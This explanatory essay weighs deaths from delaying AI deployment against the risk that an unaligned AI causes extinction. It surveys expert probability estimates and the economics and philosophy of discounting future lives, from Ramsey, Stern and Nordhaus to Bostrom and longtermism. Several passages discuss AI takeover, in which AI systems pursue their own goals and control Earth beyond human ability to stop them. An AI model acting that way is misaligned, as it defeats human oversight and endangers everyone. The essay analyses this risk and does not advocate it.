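# Present lives and future risks in the decision to deploy unaligned AI

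## Saving lives now or avoiding a later catastrophe

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. A superintelligence far exceeds people at that work. Several companies are trying to build both, and many of the hoped-for benefits are medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that return old people to youthful health.

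The difficulty is alignment, which means making an AI's goals reliably match what its developers or humanity want. An AI is unaligned if nobody has done this. It may still turn out harmless, but a capable enough system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

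Deployment means putting a system to work at scale, as distinct from building or testing it. If developers deploy a general AI before they have aligned it, both its medical benefits and a disaster may come sooner. If they wait, alignment research may catch up, but people will meanwhile die of illnesses that the AI might have cured. Many people in the industry want at least the option of waiting. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Bostrom argues that waiting is dangerous too, and he likens early deployment to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

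### Counting the deaths on each side

About 63 million people died in 2025, out of a world population of around 8.2 billion, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu 2023), a page that is kept up to date. That is about 173,000 deaths a day. Bostrom uses the rounder figure of 170,000, which comes to 62 million a year. The average mortality hazard, or chance of dying within a year, is therefore about 0.77% on the higher count and 0.76% on the lower.

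Three quarters of deaths in 2023 came from non-communicable diseases, with heart disease at 32% of all deaths and cancers at 18%, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. So an AI that made great advances against the diseases of later life would be addressing the causes of most deaths. Preventing some of the other deaths requires no new science. Five million children under five die each year, many of them from infections that vaccines, basic medicines and rehydration could prevent or treat.

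Now suppose that deploying an unaligned AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), or about 13 years of ordinary mortality. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. Ordinary causes kill that many people in about seven weeks.

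Counting only deaths, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability that everyone dies by more than about 0.77 percentage points. If a year of alignment research cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the delay would lose up to 63 million lives and save 164 million in expectation. If the research cut the risk only to 9.5%, the delay would save 41 million, and waiting would be the worse choice. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast alignment research can reduce the risk, which a high estimate of the risk does not settle.

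The bare count is crude in at least two ways. It leaves out everyone who would have been born if humanity had survived, which understates the harm of a catastrophe. It also attributes every death during the wait to the delay, as though AI would end all dying on the day it was deployed, which overstates the harm of waiting, probably by a lot. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast life expectancy in the United States, which is now 79 years. The median forecast for 2100 was 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, 2026). The ten-year difference would be a very large benefit, but it is far short of the rejuvenation Bostrom has in mind.

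### How likely is a catastrophe?

Recent estimates differ widely, partly because forecasters are estimating the chances of different events. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay in TIME, estimates the chance that everyone dies. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of AI. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, by which Christiano means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run things on Earth and nobody can stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that Christiano said in a Toronto lecture that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

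The Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold for catastrophe when it surveyed its experts in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The institute asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, and a "slow" one, in which it is only a capable assistant. *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), reports two more estimates, one by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and one by a set of AI programs that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues use to predict AI disasters.

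| Forecaster | Event | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Everyone dies | No date; actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide it | About 50% |
| Hubinger, in Harford | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, in Constantin | AI takeover | Within 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
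| The same experts, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| AI forecasting programs, in Harford | About a billion people die | By 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |

Christiano's figure covers a single year and would be higher over a longer period. It also depends on what developers do, and he put the risk at "significantly more than" 10% if they race ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can, which is close to Irving's number.

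Irving's estimate and the expert panel's differ by more than their probabilities suggest. Irving's 50% chance of universal death means 4.1 billion expected deaths, or 65 years of ordinary mortality. The panel's 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 means at least 82 million, or about 16 months' worth. The panel's expected toll could be much higher, since such a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth. Counting deaths alone, Irving's estimate could justify decades of delay, while the panel's minimum could not justify two years.

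An earlier study of 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also found disagreement on this scale. Worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Some critics think that nobody should use such numbers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Amanda Shendruk (2026) calls them hunches, because AI has never caused an extinction and there is no record from which to calculate a rate. Shendruk adds that they draw attention away from the harm AI does today, such as fraud with faked videos. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who called 10% "not unreasonable", concedes that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".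 Irving doesn't claim precision either, but argues that people have to act without an answer because researchers will not settle the basic disagreements before it is too late to change course.

The critics are right that these figures measure opinion, and they are a poor guide to whether the risk is 5% or 50%. But those who dismiss the figures have no better evidence that the risk is near zero, and even a few percentage points of risk affect how much delay is justified.

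### Four contrasts in one phrase

People often describe the choice as one between present lives and future risks. This description conflates four contrasts: sooner versus later, existing versus possible people, likely versus speculative harm, and letting people die versus killing them. One contrast can be present without the others, so an argument that relies on one may get no support from the rest.

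Timing is the most obvious of the four. Disease kills people today, and an AI catastrophe would come later, but Hubinger's estimate is for the next ten years and Christiano's is for the next one. If everyone died ten years from now, then at current birth and death rates the dead would include about 7.6 billion people who are alive today and about 1.3 billion children born in the meantime. Someone who cares only about people alive today would therefore still count the large majority of these deaths. The medical benefits can also be far in the future, and most of the Americans who would enjoy a higher life expectancy in 2100 have not been born yet.

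The decision also depends on whether people who do not yet exist count at all, which philosophers dispute. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which here usually means those alive now. On an impersonal view, good lives add value whoever has them, including people who will exist only if we choose one way. The loss from extinction is 8.2 billion lives on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view adds every later generation, and a delay of a few decades looks small by comparison. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly or even most in deciding what to do now, usually starts from the impersonal view. Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so its conclusions do not apply to anyone who gives future generations much weight.

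Disease will certainly kill people, but the number of deaths an earlier AI would prevent is a forecast, as is the risk of the disaster those deaths are often weighed against. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would be a key factor in the near term, and pointed to poverty and weak health systems instead. The same institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Both sets of figures rest on judgments about conditions nobody has observed, so it would be odd to treat the first as solid and dismiss the second as guesswork.

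The decision also involves the moral difference between killing and letting die. A developer who withholds an AI lets sick people die of their illnesses, while one whose AI kills everyone has caused those deaths, even if unintentionally. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they will want much better odds than break-even before deploying. The distinction is less clear when a government bans deployment, because the ban actively stops other people from offering a cure. Deployment also raises a problem of consent, since a company that deploys an unaligned AI imposes the risk on billions of people who have had no say, whereas a surgical patient accepts the risk for himself.

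### Reasons to count later harms for less

Someone who grants that the people at risk are alive today may still want to count a death in ten years for less than a death now. Economists do this with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit or harm counts for less than the same one today. At a rate of *r*, a harm *t* years away counts 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* as much as the same harm today.

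The British government sets such a rate for judging public spending, and its method is useful because it keeps the reasons for discounting apart. The parts appear in the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*:

- Later people may be richer, and an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The government expects consumption per person to grow by 2% a year and adds 2 percentage points for this.
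- The future is uncertain, and some disaster may wipe out the benefit before anyone enjoys it. This adds 1 point.
- Pure time preference counts welfare for less only because it comes later. This adds 0.5 points. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* describes it as society's "impatience".

At a combined discount rate of 3.5% a year, 820 million deaths ten years from now weigh as much as about 580 million deaths today (820 million divided by 1.035^10, or 1.41). That is still more than nine years of ordinary mortality.

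Even this reduction is too large for a decision about lives. Growing wealth is a reason to care less about a future person's extra pound, but a death is no smaller a loss because the victim was rich. The British government therefore leaves out the wealth component when it discounts health benefits, which lowers the rate to 1.5%. (Health economists usually measure these benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life weighted by how good they are.) The discount rate also includes a part for uncertainty, and anyone who has already multiplied the deaths by the probability of a catastrophe would count that risk twice by discounting for it again. Bostrom leaves this part out because his models include the risk of dying separately.

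Only pure time preference remains. At the British rate of 0.5% a year, the 820 million deaths ten years from now weigh as much as 780 million today, so it barely affects a decision about a catastrophe this decade. Over a thousand years, the same rate divides the weight of a life by almost 150. Discounting does not always favour deploying sooner, because the extra years of life that AI medicine might bring also lie in the future. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether pure time preference is defensible, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves's survey of the debate takes most of its examples from climate change.

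## Discounting future lives: the climate policy dispute

People who cut greenhouse gas emissions pay now, while most of the benefit goes to people who will live decades or centuries later. The right amount to cut therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. In 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, led by the economist Nicholas Stern. The review called for deep and immediate cuts, and estimated that inaction would cost the equivalent of at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world output every year, now and forever.

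Most economic models had pointed to modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later, when the world would be richer. One of the best known was built by William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) attributed the gap between these models' results and Stern's mainly to Stern's near-zero discount rate.

### The Ramsey rule

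Both men used a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists now write the rule that grew out of his answer as:

*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate for goods, *δ* is pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as its owner gets richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it does a quarter as much. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and *η* is 1, an extra pound does about 2% less good each year. If society also discounts welfare itself by 1% a year, the discount rate for goods is about 3%, and an investment has to return at least that much each year to be worthwhile.

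Economists also read *η* as a measure of aversion to inequality. Greaves explains this in *Discounting for climate change* with the example of a leaky bucket, which carries money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 and loses some on the way. With *η* at 1, the transfer is worthwhile if at least 40p of each pound arrives. With *η* at 2, 16p is enough. Future people will probably be richer than we are, so a high *η* is a reason for us to sacrifice less for them.

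| | Pure time preference (*δ*) | Inequality aversion (*η*) | Growth (*g*) | Rate for goods (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus, 2006 | 3%, falling to about 1% over 300 years | 1 | about 2% | about 5% at first |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% |
| French government, 2005 | 0% | 2 | 2% | 4% |

The figures come from Greaves's survey, except for Nordhaus's 2006 values. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a slightly different pure rate for Nordhaus's later work, 1.5%. The French row shows that a government can reject pure time preference altogether and still discount later goods at 4% a year.

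### From discount rates to carbon prices

Nordhaus tested how much the discount rate mattered by running his climate model, DICE, three times. Each run produced an "optimal" carbon price, the charge at which the cost of cutting emissions a little further equals the damage avoided.

With Nordhaus's usual values, the price was $17 per ton of carbon in 2005, rising to $84 in 2050 and $270 in 2100. Emissions would fall by 6% at first and by 25% in 2100. He then changed only the pure rate, from 3% to Stern's 0.1%. The 2005 price jumped to $159, and emissions would fall by 50% by 2015. The Stern Review's price was $311. Nordhaus could not explain the remaining difference because Stern's team had used another model.

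In the third run Nordhaus kept the pure rate at 0.1% but raised *η* to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed interest rates and saving. The price fell back to just under $20. Someone who cares about every generation equally can therefore still favour a gradual climate policy if they care a good deal about inequality and expect later generations to be much richer.

Nordhaus also thought that near-zero discounting led to absurd conclusions. He imagined scientists finding a flaw in the climate system that would reduce world output by 0.01% a year, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. By his calculation, Stern's assumptions would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. Even a 10% chance of the flaw would justify paying about $1 trillion. He worried that governments reasoning this way might start wars over dangers centuries away, including "speculative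 futuristic technologies". This is a fair warning about acting on weak forecasts of the distant future, but it applies less to a danger that forecasters place within the next few decades.

### Discounting goods and discounting deaths

Ramsey warned that the rate for discounting money differs from the rate for discounting welfare. A person who can lend at 5% should value £100 now and £105 next year equally, because they can exchange either for the other, but that doesn't mean they should care 5% less about next year's pain.

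In his third run, Nordhaus got back to a high discount rate by assuming that future people will be rich. But the wealth term drops out when discounting deaths, as it does when the British government discounts health benefits. That leaves only *δ*, and Stern and Nordhaus disagreed widely about its value. Their disagreement is therefore harder to avoid for lives than for carbon prices.

The table below gives the number of later deaths that would weigh as much as one death today.

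| Yearly rate | In 10 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern's pure rate) | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.5% | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 3% (Nordhaus's initial pure rate) | 1.3 | 19 | 2.6 million |
| 5% (Nordhaus's rate for goods) | 1.6 | 132 | 39 billion |

At a 3% discount rate, saving one person today is as good as saving 19 people a century from now. At 5%, one death today outweighs the deaths of 39 billion people 500 years from now, nearly five times the world's present population. The bottom two rows show the result of applying a rate from a financial calculation to lives. They do not describe Nordhaus's view of the far future, because he did not apply his rate for goods to deaths in this way, and his pure rate declines over time.

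Governments already make some decisions of this kind. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit used the example of accidental deaths from escaped radiation. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that rules for nuclear waste require the chance of a leak over ten thousand years to be very small. He observed in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995) that such rules make sense only if regulators hardly discount at all, since even a modest rate gives almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

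### The case for treating all generations alike

Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. This objection appeals to impartiality. If curing a headache does someone a certain amount of good, it is hard to see why the date should change how much that good matters. Nordhaus later dismissed Stern's position as a product of British utilitarianism, but Mogensen replies that many critics of utilitarianism share it, including John Rawls, perhaps the best known of the twentieth century.

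Greaves's survey includes an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen that doesn't rely on this intuition. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems obviously better, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. But at a pure rate of 3%, a life a hundred years later counts for about a nineteenth as much, so discounting favours the earlier life, which is worse for her.

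Discounting also has an implausible implication about the past. If welfare loses weight with every year, then deaths in 1926 were far worse than deaths today. Someone can avoid this by discounting only the future, but this leads to foreseeable regret. Suppose a government in 2026 uses a 3% rate and can prevent either ten deaths in 2036 or thirteen in 2046. It will prevent the ten, since the thirteen later deaths count as only 9.7 of the earlier ones. In 2046, when both groups lie in the present or the past, the government will count them equally and conclude that it should have saved the thirteen, as it could have predicted in 2026. Greaves notes that such regret is arguably less serious than an inconsistency that leads people to reverse their own plans halfway through, so this is an objection to discounting but not a refutation.

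### Five defences of pure time preference

#### Democratic will

People discount their own future welfare, and some economists conclude that a democratic government should do so on their behalf. Arrow observed that people who save for their heirs in effect discount their heirs' welfare too.

Evidence about what the public wants supports this argument less than it seems to. Arrow cited a 1994 survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which respondents gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away, whereas a constant 3% discount rate would give the later benefits a nineteenth of the weight of the earlier ones. The more basic problem is that future people have no vote. A majority may be entitled to take risks with its own welfare, but its impatience doesn't determine what it owes to people outside the electorate. Even if officials must follow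 voters' preferences, voters still have to decide what those preferences ought to be.

Applying the argument to AI would also require evidence about what people want from AI. General data on impatience do not provide this, because people who discount the future when deciding how much to save may still prefer to wait for a safer system.

#### Market behaviour

Nordhaus chose his pure rate so that his model would match market interest rates and actual saving. But market data determine only the sum of the pure rate and *η* times the growth rate. If capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, an *η* of 1 implies a pure rate of 3%, while an *η* of 2.5 implies a pure rate of zero. Nordhaus showed that both combinations fit the same interest rate, so we cannot infer from market data alone how much people discount welfare.

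It is also unclear which market rate to use. American companies earned high returns on their capital, but short-term US Treasury bills, which carry very little risk, returned an average of only 1% a year above inflation between 1889 and 1978. Arrow concluded that even a wholly market-based approach need not lead to a high discount rate. Greaves adds that private returns leave out costs and benefits to third parties, so they can differ widely from the returns to society.

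Market returns do matter when deciding how to spend a fixed budget. If £1 million invested today would pay for twice as much medical care in twenty years, that is a reason to consider investing it. The calculation concerns what money can buy, and it gives no reason to treat a patient in twenty years as half as important as a patient today.

#### Excessive sacrifice

Arrow thought the impartial view reasonable but rejected it because it would require people to save too much. In a simple model with no pure time preference, a nation should save a share of its income equal to 1/*η*. The estimates available to him put *η* at 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey's illustrative figures had likewise implied that a family with an income of £500 ought to save about £300.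 Nordhaus calculated that Stern's values, applied to the whole economy, would require people to cut their consumption immediately by 14%, or about $6 trillion a year. The beneficiaries would be much richer than the people making the sacrifice. On the Stern Review's growth forecast, consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, and severe climate damage would still leave it at $81,000.

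The economist Tjalling Koopmans made a related argument, which supposes that the world lasts forever. If one generation can make a sacrifice that gives every later generation a tiny benefit, the benefits add up without limit, and almost any sacrifice becomes worthwhile. Arrow found this argument decisive and suggested, "very tentatively", a pure rate of about 1%.

There are other ways to avoid these demands. A higher *η* reduces the required saving, which falls to 44% of income in the simple model with Nordhaus's value of 2.25. Faster technical progress can reduce it further. The economist Partha Dasgupta points out that the problems with infinity disappear at any positive discount rate, however small, so they can't justify a rate of 1% or 3%. The best reply seems to be Cowen and Parfit's 1992 argument that people can value future welfare as much as present welfare without being obliged to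 always do whatever produces the most value. Someone can accept a limit on how much morality demands of them without pretending that the people who lose out matter less. Such a limit also applies only when the demands are too great, whereas a discount rate reduces the weight of every later harm, including those that would cost very little to prevent.

The worry about sacrifice is more serious for delaying AI than for saving. A person who saves too much goes without some consumption, but a patient who dies waiting for a cure loses the rest of their life, and may be poor as well as sick. This is a good reason to count the deaths during a delay in full and to ask whether anyone may impose them, but it does not justify discounting the deaths in a catastrophe, which would also kill most of the patients whom early deployment had saved.

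#### Special obligations

Most people think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers. They are also closer to their children than to their great-grandchildren, so perhaps it is permissible to care less about each later generation. Stern rejected pure time preference, but described this as the only ethical argument for it that has some force. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship and defends it carefully.

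One of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships make no difference when someone is inflicting grave harm. Mogensen answers that they plainly do, since diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one seems much harder to justify if the one is your own child. Mogensen adds that large policies change who will be born, so people in the distant future may owe their existence to the policy that damages their world, which makes it unclear whether the policy harms them. This second reply would not much help a company whose AI caused a disaster within ten years, because most of the victims would be people who are already alive.

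Parfit's other objection was that concern for descendants should never fall below concern for strangers, as it eventually does under a constant discount rate. At 1.5% a year, a descendant 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as a person today. This would be acceptable only if we cared more about one of our own than about 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks is excessive. He concludes that the rate must decline and that the weight of a future person should never fall below about 1/500.

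Kinship also seems unable to support one discount rate for a whole society, because my descendants are strangers to you. Mogensen answers with an example in which two parents, who are strangers to each other, can together rescue two of three drowning people. One is the first parent's child, one is the second's, and one is unrelated to either. Together the parents have most reason to save their two children, although neither has any special reason to save the other's child. In the same way, everyone alive today may together have reason to care most about the next generation, all their children. Mogensen suggests that this shared point of view suits problems that need international action, and names risks from AI as one of them.

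Even so, discounting by kinship reduces the weight of future lives much less than ordinary discounting does. If each future person counts for at least 1/500 as much as a person alive now, a future population of more than 4.1 trillion would still outweigh the present 8.2 billion. Mogensen accepts that the present generation may have to make very large sacrifices for its descendants. For a near-term catastrophe, partiality favours caution, because the victims would be the people making the decision and their children.

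#### The chance of extinction

Stern allowed one reason for a positive *δ*, the possibility that humanity may not survive to enjoy a later benefit. His rate of 0.1% a year implies about a 10% chance of extinction per century. Discounting for this risk is sound when the danger is outside the decision-maker's control. A government building a sea wall, for example, can't do much about asteroids.

The chance that an unaligned AI causes extinction depends on whether and when developers deploy it. An analyst who includes this risk in a fixed discount rate assumes it is the same whether developers deploy now or wait, and so leaves out the main benefit of waiting. The analysis needs a separate probability of extinction for each option, and only the background risk from other causes belongs in the discount rate.

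None of the five defences gives much support to a pure discount rate of 3% for deaths. Kinship supports a modest, declining discount between generations, and background risk supports a small discount for everybody.

### What experts recommend

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to settle the matter by asking 2,160 colleagues for their opinions on the right discount rate, and published the results in 2001. He averaged the weights that their rates give to a future benefit, rather than the rates themselves, and this produces a rate that falls over time. Suppose there is an even chance that the correct rate is 1% or 5%. After a hundred years the two weights are 0.37 and 0.008, and their average corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%. After five hundred years it corresponds to about 1.1%, because the 5% rate then contributes almost nothing to the average. Greaves warns that the method has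 no firm foundation, because the economist Christian Gollier showed that an equally natural way of averaging makes the rate rise over time.

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate, but he also thought that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they admitted, and that uncertainty about a catastrophe might matter more than the choice of rate.

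A later survey, *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), covered the parts of the discount rate separately. Moritz Drupp and colleagues questioned more than 200 experts who had published on the subject. The median recommendation for the overall rate was 2%, which over three quarters of the experts found acceptable. For pure time preference alone, the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the most common answer zero. Most of the experts did not derive their overall rate from the simple Ramsey rule. Some of the same researchers later questioned philosophers, and their main finding is the title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. These surveys cannot establish which rate is correct, but they show that a pure rate of 3% is well above what most specialists would now defend.

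Official US discount rates have changed considerably. The government set a rate of 10% for public investment in 1972 and lowered it to 7% in 1992. Arrow thought both rates indefensible. At 10%, a dollar fifty years from now is worth less than one cent today. In 2003, the government instructed federal agencies to evaluate regulations at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced those rates with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance. All of these rates apply to the value of goods, not to how much a future person's life matters.

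### A catastrophe within ten years

Suppose Nordhaus's initial 3% is the right discount rate for deaths. A death ten years from now then counts for 74% of a death today, so the 820 million expected deaths from a 10% risk of extinction would still weigh as much as about 610 million deaths today.

Discounting has an equally limited effect on the decision to wait. If the catastrophe is ten years away and the deaths during a one-year delay are immediate, a 3% rate raises the reduction in risk needed to justify the delay from about 0.77 percentage points to 1.03. Discounting would therefore reverse the answer only if a year of alignment research lowered the risk by an amount between those two figures, and nobody can estimate the benefits of a year's research that precisely. Pure time preference also makes little difference if, as Christiano thinks, an AI takeover could come within a year, because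 a 3% rate reduces the weight of deaths one year away by less than 3%.

Discounting has a larger effect on dangers later in the century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for rapid progress, about half of this century's risk falls after 2050. At a 3% discount rate, a death in 2075 counts for less than a quarter as much as a death today.

Discounting affects later generations most. Suppose humanity continued forever at its present size. At a pure rate of 3%, all future years of life would count as much as about 33 undiscounted years for the present population. If each person alive now had forty years left, those years would make up about 23 of the 33, and all later generations together would account for the other ten. At Stern's 0.1%, the total is about 1,000 years, nearly all of it belonging to people not yet born. A high pure rate therefore brings the impersonal view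 close to the person-affecting one, while a low rate lets the far future dominate, as longtermists think it should.

Discounting shrinks the value of very long lives in the same way, which weakens the case for deploying early. Suppose an AI could let someone with forty years left live for another thousand instead. Without discounting, the rest of that person's life becomes 25 times as valuable. At a 3% discount rate, the thousand years count as 33 and the forty as 23, so it becomes only about 1.4 times as valuable. Kinship can't justify this reduction, because the later years belong to the same person. Anyone who discounts them has to cite that person's own impatience, or the chance that they will die before enjoying those years. Economic models that weigh long lives against extinction are therefore sensitive to the discount rate, even though it hardly affects the count of deaths.

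## The size of the future: Bostrom's argument of 2003

Without pure time preference, the weight of later generations depends on how many people could live in them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated a number so large that the deaths of everyone now alive look small in comparison. Twenty-three years later, he compared early deployment to risky surgery, but most of the 2003 paper counts against deploying early.

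### Lives lost per second

Stars are burning now whose energy nobody uses. A civilisation that had settled other star systems could support people with that energy, so every moment of delay costs the lives it would have supported. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and estimated the loss in two ways:

- If 10^10 biological humans could live around each of the supercluster's 10^13 stars, it could hold 10^23 people at a time. That comes to more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives for each second of delay.
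- If computers can run human minds, the number is far higher. The energy of one star might power 10^42 operations a second, and a brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could then hold 10^38 people at a time, and each second of delay costs about 10^29 lives.

Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the world's present population for each second of delay. These people would never exist, rather than die, but a total utilitarian, who thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, still counts each good life that never happens as a loss. On this view, bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. This seems to support building powerful AI as fast as possible.

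### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, because humanity might never settle it. The delays that people can cause or prevent last years or decades, which is short compared with the billions of years that galaxies last. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

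A little algebra recovers this figure. Suppose a spacefaring civilisation would last until a fixed date *T* years from now and would produce the same amount of good each year. Humanity has a probability *p* of getting that far, and waiting *d* years would raise the probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) = *p* × *T*, or *d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01)

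A probability cannot exceed 1, so the acceptable delay is at least 1% of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, that is ten million years.

If we count only present deaths, a one-year delay in deploying AI is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.77 percentage points. By Bostrom's reasoning, a reduction of one part in a billion is enough. He concluded that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk.

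### A different answer for people alive today

Bostrom treated person-affecting utilitarians separately. Large decisions change who will be born, so they make hardly anyone in the distant future better or worse off. In practice, only people alive now count on this view.

If none of the people alive today will live to see space settled, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life on average. Bostrom compared this loss in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes it very important but not overriding. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1% that some of them will live that long, since AI or medicine might reverse ageing within their lifetimes. They could then gain billions of years of experience. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, which makes 40 years negligible by comparison.

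Someone who reasons this way wants humanity to survive and present people to live long enough to benefit. Speed therefore matters as well as safety, and they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 models quantify this trade-off. His 2003 conclusion depended on extra years of life keeping their value. He granted that extra money soon stops making people much happier, but saw no clear reason why the same should be true of extra healthy years.

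### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill defended a similar conclusion under a broader set of moral assumptions. Strong longtermism is a view about the most important decisions people face today. It holds that the options close to best overall are also close to best for the far future (from about a hundred years from now), and that they do much more good then than in the near future.

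Their benchmark for near-term good was distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compared this with spending to reduce three dangers, using three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size and lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might. The table gives the expected number of lives gained per $100.

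| Spending | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and judged that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. They acknowledged that no hard evidence supports these figures. This is a weakness because AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets on the lowest estimate.

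Greaves and MacAskill's argument for AI safety can also appeal to people who reject total utilitarianism. If an asteroid killed everyone, there would be no future people, so preventing the impact has long-term value only if it is good for extra people to exist. But they expect an AI that took over to create a large population, perhaps of conscious AIs, and to control it for as long as civilisation lasts. Making AI safer would then improve the lives of a population that will exist either way. Most views count that as a benefit, including many that give no value to creating people.

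### Does this discount present suffering?

Formally, a child with malaria today counts as much as a child born in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the near-term benefits are small in themselves. Their case depends on a zero rate of pure time preference, and they accept that it would fail at even a modest positive rate.

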